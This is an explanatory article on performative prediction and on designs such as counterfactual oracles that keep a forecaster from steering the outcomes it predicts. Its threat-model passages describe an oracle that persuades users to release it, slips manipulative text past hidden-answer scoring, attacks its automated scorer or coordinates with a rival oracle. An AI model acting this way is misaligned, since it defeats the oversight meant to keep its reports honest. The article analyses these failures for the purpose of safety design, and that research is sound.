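# Objective designs that remove a predictor's incentive to make its targets predictable

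## Why accuracy can reward making the world easier to predict

Many machine-learning systems predict what people will do, and their designers train and compare them by how accurate the predictions are. A bank sets a loan's interest rate using a model's estimate of whether the borrower will repay, and a video service decides what to show using a model's estimate of which clips a viewer will open. People's behaviour shifts in response. Such a system can improve its accuracy by learning more about the world or by pushing the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have proposed objectives and training methods meant to reward the learning without rewarding the pushing.

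A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting its users better or by changing who its users are and what they like, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Suppose its error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with a click counted as 1 and no click as 0. For a viewer who opens cookery videos half the time, the average error is 0.25 even if the recommender forecasts that probability correctly. For a viewer who opens them 95 per cent of the time, a correct forecast gives an average error of about 0.05. More data about the first viewer can't bring her error below 0.25, but the recommender can still lower its average error by showing her videos that turn her into a habitual cookery watcher, or by boring her until she leaves the service.

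Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. They do not regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works well, for example, prevents the collisions it predicts. The worry is about shifts that raise the system's score without serving the purpose behind it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that could reward creators for consistency so that their audience sizes become easier to forecast.

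### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a number of points. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score is highest only for the true probabilities. Squared error, known as the Brier score, has this property once its sign is reversed so that more points are better. So does the logarithmic score, which is the cross-entropy loss of language-model training, again with the sign reversed. For an event of probability q, a forecast p has an expected squared error of

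(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures the event's inherent uncertainty, which is greatest at q = 0.5. If the forecaster cannot influence q, it can reduce only the first term, and reporting p = q brings that term to zero.

Performative prediction is prediction in which publishing or acting on the forecast changes the outcome. The outcome's probability q then depends on the forecast p through a reaction function f, so that q = f(p), and the proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected score no longer holds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority behind it would invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied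 in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. Their argument needs only that f is continuous, because a continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where f(p) = p. A forecast at such a crossing is called a fixed point, or self-fulfilling answer, and is still correct after publication.

The 1954 result shows that such a forecast exists, but not whether someone maximizing a score would choose it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, distinguishes two notions that coincide when predictions have no effect. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

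- A model is *performatively optimal* if its θ minimizes the expected loss over D(θ), so that the model's own effect on the data counts.
- A model with parameters θ* is *performatively stable* if θ* minimizes the expected loss over D(θ*), with that distribution taken as given.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers because incoming data never contradict the model, even though some other model might have a lower loss after its own deployment. Retraining on fresh data tends toward stability under suitable conditions, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to every online algorithm whose average regret vanishes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a single probability forecast under a strictly proper score, the stable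 forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

### A worked case: forecasting a fuel shortage

Suppose an official forecaster publishes a probability p that a town's petrol stations will run dry next week. Alarming forecasts send drivers to the pumps, so the probability of a shortage after publication is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the forecaster publishes nothing, the probability is 0.3. The expected squared error of a published forecast is

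f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.20 + 0.10p.

The squared terms cancel because the slope of f is exactly one half, and the error rises linearly with the forecast. The performatively optimal report is therefore 0, meaning that a shortage is impossible, even though the pumps then run dry one time in five.

| Published forecast p | Probability of a shortage f(p) | Miss (p − f(p))² | Remaining uncertainty f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Expected squared error |
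|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The only fixed point is 0.4. A forecaster who reports it is exactly right about the probability and has an expected loss of 0.24. Reporting 0 lowers the expected loss to 0.20. The report's inaccuracy adds 0.04, but the loss from the remaining uncertainty falls by 0.08 because the town is calmer and so more predictable.

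Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a deployed model's loss into two parts: its loss on a reference distribution, which only learning can reduce, and the change in loss from moving the data away from that distribution, which they call steering. If the reference is the undisturbed town, where the probability of a shortage is 0.3, a report of 0 has an expected error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an honest report of 0.3. Steering then lowers the error of the 0 report by 0.10, to 0.20, which is less than the expected error of any other report.

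In this town the steering happens to do some good, since fewer people run out of petrol. But if the reaction function were ten points higher, at f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected error would be 0.30 − 0.10p and the best report would be 1. The forecaster would then say that a shortage was certain, and one would occur four times out of five. The score favours whichever outcome the forecast can make more likely, regardless of whether people want it.

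Weaker feedback produces less exaggeration. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on a visible feature and, weakly, on the model's own forecast. With the parameters set to μ = ε = 0.2, a model that ignored the feedback would report a 70 per cent chance of heads when the feature favours heads. The stable report, 75 per cent, is accurate. The optimal report is about 83 per cent, but heads then comes up only about 77 per cent of the time. The optimal model is equally overconfident about tails when the feature favours tails.

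### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues asked how general this is. Their results hold for any strictly proper scoring rule and cover both human experts and AI systems, on the assumption that the forecaster knows the reaction function and maximizes the expected score. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and let g be the slope of G. Any best report strictly between 0 and 1 then satisfies

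p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the forecaster's inaccuracy. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence on the event, g′(p) is how sharply the rule penalizes a small misreport, and g(p) is something like a financial stake in the event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post from which the paper grew, explains the stake by treating the forecaster as a trader. Maximizing a proper score is equivalent to trading in a market for securities that pay one dollar if the event happens. A trader who has bought every share available up to her honest price owns many shares. If buying one more at a slight loss makes the event likelier, the rise in value of her other shares can cover the loss. In the fuel example, the stake at the honest report of 0.4 is −0.2 (for squared error, g(p) = 2p − 1), which is equivalent to a bet against the shortage.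 Multiplying this stake by the influence of 0.5 gives −0.10, so the error falls at a rate of 0.10 per unit as the forecast is lowered from 0.4.

An honest report can therefore be the best one only if the forecast has no influence at exactly that point or the stake there is zero, which for squared error happens only at even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, this coincidence has probability zero for all forecasts short of certainty. Even when the world damps the forecast's influence and has a single fixed point, a report other than the fixed point can score better. They construct a damped reaction function where this happens for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point between 0 and 1. The function mixes the report with the fixed point, f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*, and the fuel shortage is the case α = 0.5, p* = 0.4.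 When α is close to zero, almost any report nearly fulfils itself, so the forecaster can choose whichever scores best.

The possible error grows with the forecast's influence on the outcome. If f changes by at most L times the change in the forecast, the best report is off by at most L/2 under squared error and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. When L is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most these bounds divided by 1 − L. The logarithmic score does better partly because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited. In the fuel example, it raises the best report from 0 to about 0.18, which is still eleven percentage points below the true shortage rate of about 0.29.

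Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that these errors are common, at least in toy settings. With two outcomes and linear reaction functions, the worst-case error across all positions of the fixed point reached the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. They then drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions over five outcomes and found the optimal report for 948 of them within a two-minute limit. On average, the optimal report was a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. The position of the fixed point predicted inaccuracy somewhat better than the strength of the influence did (correlations of 0.41 and 0.31), with larger errors when the fixed point was far from the uniform distribution. Real reaction functions are unlikely to be linear, and the researchers did not measure one for a deployed forecaster, so these results show little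 more than that the effect need not be small.

How much influence a real system has is an empirical question. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data through any available action. They prove that the gain from steering participants, compared with ordinary training on past data, is at most a multiple of this power. In their market model, a monopolist that personalizes its decisions has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. The dominant recommender on a large platform could therefore gain more from steering than a minor forecaster among many, which has little to gain by adjusting its forecasts to influence outcomes.

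Matters get worse when a reaction function has several fixed points, because the score then ranks them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with readers withdrawing money according to the forecast. Their reaction function,

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

has self-fulfilling answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared errors there are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster has reason to avoid the middle answer and none to prefer a bank that probably survives over one that probably fails. An asymmetric proper rule can break the tie in favour of the failure. And if the forecaster may also give answers that are not fixed points, squared error breaks the tie by itself: the best report of all is 1, after which the run happens with probability 0.946 and the expected error is only 0.054. The best reassuring report, about 0.03, has an error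 of about 0.078.

A general theorem shows that, among fixed points, a strictly proper score always favours the extreme ones, and a score that treats both outcomes alike always favours the more confident forecast. In a forum post on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein extend this to argue that because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under a machine's control. Their argument goes well beyond the theorem, which only ranks outcomes that some available report would bring about. But the theorem does show that the incentive is towards predictability, and nothing in it implies that this incentive weakens as the forecaster gains influence.

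### Why a better scoring formula is not enough

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can penalize small misreports heavily enough to keep the best report as close to the truth as desired. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g/g′ equals 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K achieves this. But the penalties then vary enormously with the true probability. Holding the error in the fuel example to one percentage point with this rule requires K = 50, which makes the penalty for a given misreport about four thousand times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on such a score would have almost no incentive to be accurate when the true probability is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They also prove that no proper rule gives the guarantee with three or more outcomes,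 because some error remains that shrinks no faster than in proportion to the predictor's influence.

Even a rule that secured near-perfect honesty would still give some fixed points higher expected scores than others. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* asked whether a rule could avoid this by making the best attainable expected score the same for every event, from a coin toss to a sure thing. The commenter suspected that such a rule would no longer elicit true beliefs, and a short proof confirms this.

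Fix any report r, and let the outcome have distribution q. The expected score S(r, q) is an average of the scores for the individual outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in q. The best attainable expected score is

G(q) = max over r of S(r, q),

which is a maximum of linear functions and hence convex. It can be flat or it can curve upward toward the edges. Suppose it is flat, with G(q) = c for every q. Choose a distribution q₀ that gives every outcome some probability, and a report r₀ that is best there, so that S(r₀, q₀) = c. As a function of q, S(r₀, q) is linear, never exceeds c, and touches c at an interior point. A linear function can do that only by equalling c everywhere. So r₀ is a best report whatever the truth is, and a forecaster can collect the full score by always giving the same answer. (The same reasoning disposes of a G that is a sloping straight line.)

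If a score gives a forecaster any strict reason to report different things in different worlds, the forecaster must therefore be able to expect a higher score in some worlds than in others, and a forecaster who can choose the world has a reason to choose a higher-scoring one. The argument also covers scoring forecasts in batches, which the commenter wondered about, because the expected score of a batch is linear in the joint distribution of its outcomes. It applies to any formula that uses only the forecaster's report and the outcome.

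### Where a design can intervene

The way out has to come from somewhere else in the process. For the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast, the slope of the expected loss is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) pulls the forecast toward the truth and is zero at a fixed point. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) is the reward for steering. At the honest report of 0.4 in the fuel example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.10, so a learner that follows the full slope keeps lowering its forecast until it reaches 0.

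A designer can remove the steering term by scoring the forecast against an outcome it doesn't affect, which makes f′ zero for scoring purposes. For example, the designer might score the forecaster only in weeks when nobody saw the forecast.

A designer can also keep the score and change which effects of a prediction the learner optimizes. The training update can omit the steering term and so treat the outcome as fixed, even though the prediction affects it. Where steering lowers the loss only later, for example by making users easier to predict next month, the designer can train the learner to minimize only the current step's loss.

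Alternatively, the designer can subtract an amount from the score that increases when the predictor steers the outcome. This can be a penalty for estimated influence, or the score of a rival predictor that faces the same outcome, since an easier outcome raises the rival's score too. Both methods avoid the convexity argument because they use information that a plain scoring rule lacks, either an estimate of influence or another forecast.

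### Removing an incentive, hiding it, outweighing it

These interventions differ in which incentives they leave in place, and Krueger and colleagues define terms for describing the difference. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. An incentive is *hidden* if it is present but the current training method does not reveal it. The terms matter because the same good behaviour can have different explanations. A recommender that leaves its users' tastes alone may have nothing to gain from changing them, may be unable to learn from the gain, or may not have learned how to change them.

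*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates a graphical test, from earlier work by Everitt and co-workers, for whether a system can have an incentive to control a variable. The test uses a diagram with an arrow for every direct causal influence among the system's decision, the variables in its environment and its score. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, its expected score would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision while the actual decision stayed the same. In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. When such a path exists, whether the incentive arises depends on the numerical relationships between the variables. For example, a diagram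 may include an arrow from a forecast to the outcome, but the forecast has no influence on the outcome if nobody reads it.

In the fuel example, the forecast affects drivers, drivers affect the pumps, and the state of the pumps affects the score. Suppose the designer instead scores the forecast against what happens when nothing is published. The expected error becomes (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest at 0.3, and the diagram has no path from the forecast to the scored outcome. This *removes* the incentive, and a more skilled learner will not bring it back as long as the diagram is accurate. Publishing a forecast of 0.3 would still raise the chance of a shortage to 0.35. Farquhar and colleagues warn that, under their own method, a system with no incentive to affect something may still affect it systematically as a side effect, so safety also requires such side effects to be mostly harmless.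 Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and often better, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

An update that drops the steering term leaves the diagram unchanged, so the forecast still moves the outcome and the outcome still sets the score. The learner settles at 0.4, where the remaining term is zero, even though a report of 0 would earn a better score. The training method *hides* the incentive, but another process may not. For example, a team might train several forecasters this way, with some stopping early at different reports, and keep whichever had the lowest error over the past year. A forecaster stuck at 0.1 has an average error of 0.21, which beats the honest forecaster's 0.24. The selection then rewards steering even though no individual update did. Any process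 that selects or tunes learners by results collected over many training steps is an outer loop, and it can expose an incentive that the inner training hid. Krueger and colleagues found this when they added an outer loop to otherwise well-behaved learners. Hardt and colleagues observe that choosing models by randomized experiments, an ordinary practice on platforms, optimizes the loss after deployment, including the effect of steering.

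A learner may also have hidden incentives that show up only outside its training conditions. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained only on historical records, in which its own answers never affected anything. A consequence-blind system, their term for one that ignores the effects of its answers, would fit these records just as well as a system that takes those effects into account as soon as there are any. The designer therefore cannot tell from low training error which of the two systems training has produced.

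A penalty for changing the outcome can outweigh the incentive if it is large enough. Suppose the penalty, added to the squared error, is λ times the squared change in the probability of a shortage from its undisturbed level of 0.3. The total is then 0.20 + 0.10p + λ(0.5p − 0.1)². For any λ up to 1, the best report is still 0, and the penalty changes only the forecaster's total. Above that, the best report is 0.2 − 0.2/λ, which reaches 0.1 at λ = 2 and approaches 0.2 as λ grows without limit. A forecast of 0.2 has no net effect on the town, which faces the same 30 per cent chance of a shortage as it would without a forecast. That forecast is also wrong by ten points, because the penalty rewards leaving the town undisturbed and an honest forecast would disturb it.

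## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody reads

In the fuel example, the forecaster gains nothing by steering the outcome if it is scored only in weeks when nobody saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) base their counterfactual oracle on this principle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume a worst case in which the oracle maximizes its reward and may be arbitrarily intelligent. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would trick or persuade its users into releasing it, which would bring the highest possible reward. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle gives that answer. A self-fulfilling forecast is a milder case of the same problem, because it also earns reward by influencing what readers do.

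Armstrong and O'Rourke score the oracle only on a few randomly chosen answers that no person ever sees. This rewards accuracy without rewarding manipulation, whereas switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove both rewards.

### The design step by step

Each question goes through five steps.

1. The users ask for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and specify in advance how to measure it.
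2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. A random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. This is an erasure event, written E.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do the users read the answer.
5. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, records the true value and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer came.

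The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward for an answer is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the design needs the condition

𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E] for every answer o.

Once an erasure has happened, the expected outcome is the same whatever the oracle answered. The usual proof that honesty maximizes a proper score therefore applies, and the best answer is 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. For the fuel forecaster, this is 0.3. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward of every answer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

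Without this condition, the choice of scoring formula affects which way the oracle steers. Armstrong and O'Rourke build proper scores from any strictly convex function g, as S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). With g(o) = o², this becomes 2oF − o², which differs from the negative squared error only by the term F². They point out that the oracle has no influence over F², so both formulas reward the same answer. That holds for an unread fuel forecast, where both scores are highest at 0.3. But if drivers read every forecast, a forecast p influences F. The expected value of 2pF − p² is then 0.4p, which is highest at a forecast of 1, whereas squared error makes the best forecast 0.

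The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device. Under negative squared error, an honest fuel forecast has an expected score of −0.21 if the device erases it and zero if it doesn't, so an oracle that could influence the device would prevent erasures. Under the formula 2pF − p², the expected score after an erasure is 0.09, so the oracle would try to cause erasures.

### The diagram with two worlds

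*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design with the same kind of diagram used in the test for control incentives. For an ordinary oracle, arrows lead from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. In the paper's example, an oracle forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the forecast enough, the company goes bankrupt and the oracle receives full reward.

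The counterfactual oracle can be modeled with a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual world, people read the answer and react to it. In the counterfactual world, nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the counterfactual world. The answer still influences its readers in the actual world, but no arrow leads from that world to the reward. If the diagram is accurate, the design removes the incentive to influence readers rather than hiding it.

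Each week's answer is either read or unread, so a designer can observe only one of the diagram's two worlds in any given week. Random erasures solve this by sampling the unread world. In some weeks, chosen at random, the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and the predictor is scored only on those weeks. Users read the answers in all the other weeks.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

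Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors and customers do see a forecast, the company earns 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. With a baseline profit b and a published forecast o, the profit is

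0.7b + 0.6o.

The network trains only on erased episodes, so it learns to answer b. Publishing that answer produces a profit of 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. To stay correct after publication, a forecast o would have to satisfy o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75b, or 10.5 for the same company.

In the experiment, the error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on published forecasts. By the formulas, each published forecast should eventually miss by 0.3b. The squared error averaged over the 26 companies would then be about 19, equivalent to a typical miss of 4.4 on profits that range from 0 to 32.5.

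These profits have no random element, so a self-fulfilling forecast has no error. An oracle that fully exploited its influence would report 1.75b and be exactly right. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy the design gives up, but it can't show that the design protects against manipulation, because here the forecast with the best score is also an honest one.

### Four oracles on one curve

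Armstrong later compared four designs in a simulation where the best-scoring prediction is not an honest one. An oracle repeatedly predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a random number whose average and spread depend on the prediction. The average equals the prediction at two fixed points, −2 and 4. The spread is 0 for predictions below −2.5, 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and grows with the prediction after that. Armstrong also placed a "cheating" answer with perfect accuracy in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent an output that hacks the set-up or tricks a person. The best legitimate prediction is −2.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25.

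One of the four is a low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. It must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, but people read its answers and its score depends on what happens next. The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way with a longer list. The "deluded" oracle treats outcomes as if its predictions had no effect on them. For the counterfactual oracle, an erasure replaces the published prediction with 0 on one turn in ten.

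| Design | How it chooses | Where it settles | Expected squared error when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Best of 11 whole numbers, after trying each | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Best of 101 values in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Average of outcomes on erased turns | 1 | 2 |

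The first three designs ran for 10,000 turns, and the percentages for the deluded and low-bandwidth oracles come from 1,000 runs each. The counterfactual oracle quickly settled on a prediction of 1, the average outcome when the published prediction is 0. Publishing 1 moves the average outcome to 2. Armstrong's formulas give an expected squared error of 2 in that case, twice that of the low-bandwidth oracle.

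The high-bandwidth oracle scores best by giving the cheating answer, 2.5. The low-bandwidth oracle avoids that answer only because it isn't a whole number, and would have chosen it if it had been on the list. A short list limits an oracle's possible answers but doesn't remove the reward for steering. In the fuel town, an oracle restricted to the forecasts 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would still choose 0. The counterfactual oracle can't improve its score by answering 2.5, because the published prediction on every scored turn is 0 whatever it answers. Armstrong designed the curve to produce these different behaviours, so the percentages don't indicate how often real oracles would go wrong.

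### Training on hidden episodes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the design needs a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it does not. An ordinary sequence predictor is enough if its record of past observations contains a special mark wherever an erasure occurred. The designer then asks for the best prediction of the next observation, assuming the mark comes next. The independence condition has the same form as before: given the history and the mark, the probability of each observation must not depend on the prediction.

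In this form, the learner updates on erased episodes and skips the rest. This is usually better than giving it a reward of zero for every answer that people read. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, moving the fuel forecast from 0.4 to 0.3 improves the score by 0.01 in an erased week but by only 0.0001 per week on average. A reinforcement learner has to detect that small difference among many zeros, whereas a supervised learner gets the full correction from each erased episode.

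Choosing the hidden episodes at random, after the oracle has answered, also makes the scored questions a fair sample of the ones people read. Ordinary training data grow stale once a system is in use, but erasures keep supplying current examples. (Decoupled approval, a method for reinforcement learning, similarly collects feedback on actions that a system did not carry out.)

Erased episodes can also distinguish Hudson and Treutlein's consequence-blind system from one that exploits its influence, which historical records can't do. A forecaster that expects people to read its fuel forecast will lower it to 0. If the device then erases that forecast, its expected error is higher than that of an honest 0.3. Training on erased weeks therefore penalizes the exploitation, as long as the system can't tell beforehand which weeks will be erased.

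Armstrong suggests also using the mark to estimate how manipulative the ordinary forecast might be. An oracle that can predict both with and without the mark gives two forecasts for the same event, and the gap between them is the estimate. In the fuel town the forecasts are 0.4 and 0.3. The gap is only a rough gauge, because it would be zero if silence and the self-fulfilling forecast happened to produce the same shortage rate, even though other forecasts could still change that rate a lot.

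### Erasing the answer only inside a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erases the answer in a model instead of in the real world. His oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen. The designer then edits a copy of the model so that people always see a blank screen, and the oracle chooses the answer that best predicts events in this edited "planning world". The real screen displays that answer, so users always receive one, and the real outcome again has no role in choosing it.

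The learned model must predict how people react to a blank screen, but in the real world the screen is never blank. From the fuel town's records, the model might learn that a forecast p leads to a shortage with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. It could not learn from them that silence leads to one with probability 0.3, because silence isn't a value of p. Holtman observes that random erasures solve this problem by supplying the missing cases, just as a learning agent sometimes tries an action to see what it does. He also suggests using occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. Holtman's design avoids hiding answers by relying on the model to extrapolate correctly, and nothing in its ordinary operation checks whether it does.

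### Asking a language model about a world that ignores it

A user could apply the idea to a trained language model without special training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a predictor of what its data sources will show, and a prompt as evidence about which world to predict. The user could describe a world in which nobody reads the model's output and ask what happens there.

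People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that they have done so may look for a strange explanation. Hubinger and colleagues fear that it could infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and then predict what that AI would write. They prefer a prompt that describes people committing in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, produces a certain number. The prompt then states that this number came up. It thus describes an erasure event in which the output goes unread by chance.

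Even so, the model may assign some probability to rigging, say a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone rigged the generator to produce exactly this number. If the number would come up honestly once in ten draws, seeing it raises the probability of rigging to about 1 in 10,000. If it would come up once in a thousand draws, the probability rises to about 1 in 100. Rare erasures are attractive when real answers are at stake, but here they make the hidden-AI explanation more credible. The people inside the predicted world might also take the unlikely number as a sign that they live in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

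Hubinger and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that people who ignore the model's output could still read another system's prediction of it. They are "generally pessimistic" about conditioning on unread output, and more hopeful about describing a world that contains no powerful AI systems.

They also consider asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. A model could predict events that happened between its latest training data and its own construction, but this severely limits the questions it can be asked. Describing an altered past allows more questions, provided the model's predictions don't rely on what really happened. Even then, the model might treat its own existence as fixed and predict a history that leads to it.

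### Where the guarantee can fail

The twin network removes the incentive only if nothing about a hidden answer reaches the scored world. Leaks weaken this gradually when the answer is a single number. Suppose that a fraction δ of erased fuel forecasts gets out anyway. The best report then becomes

(0.3 − 0.35δ) / (1 − δ),

until it reaches 0 when about six in seven leak. With one leak in ten the forecaster reports 0.294, and with one in two it reports 0.25. Free text is more dangerous. An oracle could attach a manipulative message to an accurate number and lose no points for it when the secret is kept. Any chance of a leak, however small, would then be enough to make the message worth including.

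The automated scorer also sees the hidden answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scorer. The scorer can be very simple, such as a program that compares the oracle's number with one from a source fixed in advance. But nobody can inspect the hidden answers without breaking the erasure, so a successful attack on the scorer might go unnoticed for a long time.

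A published forecast never affects the score for its own week, but it can affect later scores by changing how people in the town behave. After a run of calming forecasts, for example, drivers might learn not to hoard, which would make later shortages rarer and easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the task to be episodic, so that the oracle gains nothing from later questions. An outer loop can defeat this requirement if, for instance, a company compares several oracles over several years and keeps the one with the lowest error in erased weeks. This favours oracles whose published answers made the town more predictable, even though each oracle was trained one question at a time.

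#### Other oracles that people still read

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they do, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, but the users wanted to know about a world in which people read neither answer.

Separate organizations could cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. Imagine that two companies forecast fuel shortages in the same town with identical counterfactual oracles, each with its own random device and an erasure rate ε. The town reacts as before to whichever forecast it sees. When one company hides its forecast, the other usually publishes, and each oracle learns to predict a town that has read its rival. Their shared answer satisfies

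p = (1 − ε)(0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.3ε.

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the solution is 0.398, almost the same as the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.4. Neither oracle has an incentive to steer the outcome, but the hidden weeks no longer show what the town would do if undisturbed.

The incentive can return if an oracle reasons that a similarly trained rival will give the same answer as it does. It may then choose as though it were setting both forecasts, and in the fuel town the best joint answer is again 0. Hubinger and colleagues give this kind of correlation as a further reason to exclude all powerful AI systems from the predicted world. In the two-company case, it would be enough for the competitors to coordinate and share one random device, so that both oracles' answers are always erased together.

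#### Questions that the erasure itself changes

A doctor might ask whether a new treatment will work. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. If the doctor would drop the idea without an answer, the automated scorer has nothing to measure. The users must therefore decide in advance what they will do if the answer is erased, and that decision becomes part of the question. The average cost of this commitment is lower when erasures are rare. If a trial costs a million pounds and erasures happen once in a thousand questions, promising to run it adds an average of a thousand pounds per question.

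Withholding a forecast can also affect the outcome. If a town expects a forecast every Monday and none arrives, drivers may assume that officials are hiding something and fill their tanks. If this raises the chance of a shortage to 0.45, the oracle will correctly predict 0.45 for an erased week, but it will publish the same figure in weeks when no missing forecast has alarmed anyone. Independence still holds because the outcome doesn't depend on what the hidden answer was, but the prediction describes conditions that the erasure itself has changed.

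A disaster that destroyed the scorer or its records would never appear among the scored outcomes, so an oracle trained only on scored episodes would learn to underestimate how likely such disasters are.

### What the hidden answers cost

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, a weekly forecaster gets a scored answer about once every two years. Distinguishing a true shortage rate of 0.3 from one of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 scored weeks, or about 16 years of forecasts at an erasure rate of 10 per cent and about 160 years at 1 per cent. In the experiment with the 26 companies, the horizontal axis of the results counts only erased episodes, so the learning curve looks the same whatever the erasure rate and doesn't show the total number of episodes needed.

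Asking many questions at once relieves the shortage of scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a single erasure for a whole batch of questions and add together the scores for all the answers. An oracle that forecasts for 200 towns then gets 200 scored answers from one erased week, although they would count as far fewer independent answers if a refinery strike hit every town. The device must hide the whole batch, because drivers in one town could otherwise learn a good deal from the forecasts for neighbouring towns.

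Batches don't make feedback faster, because the scorer must wait for the outcome and the answer has to stay secret until then. The oracle must wait a year to learn from a forecast of next year's profits, and scoring a forecast of the climate in 2100 would be impractical.

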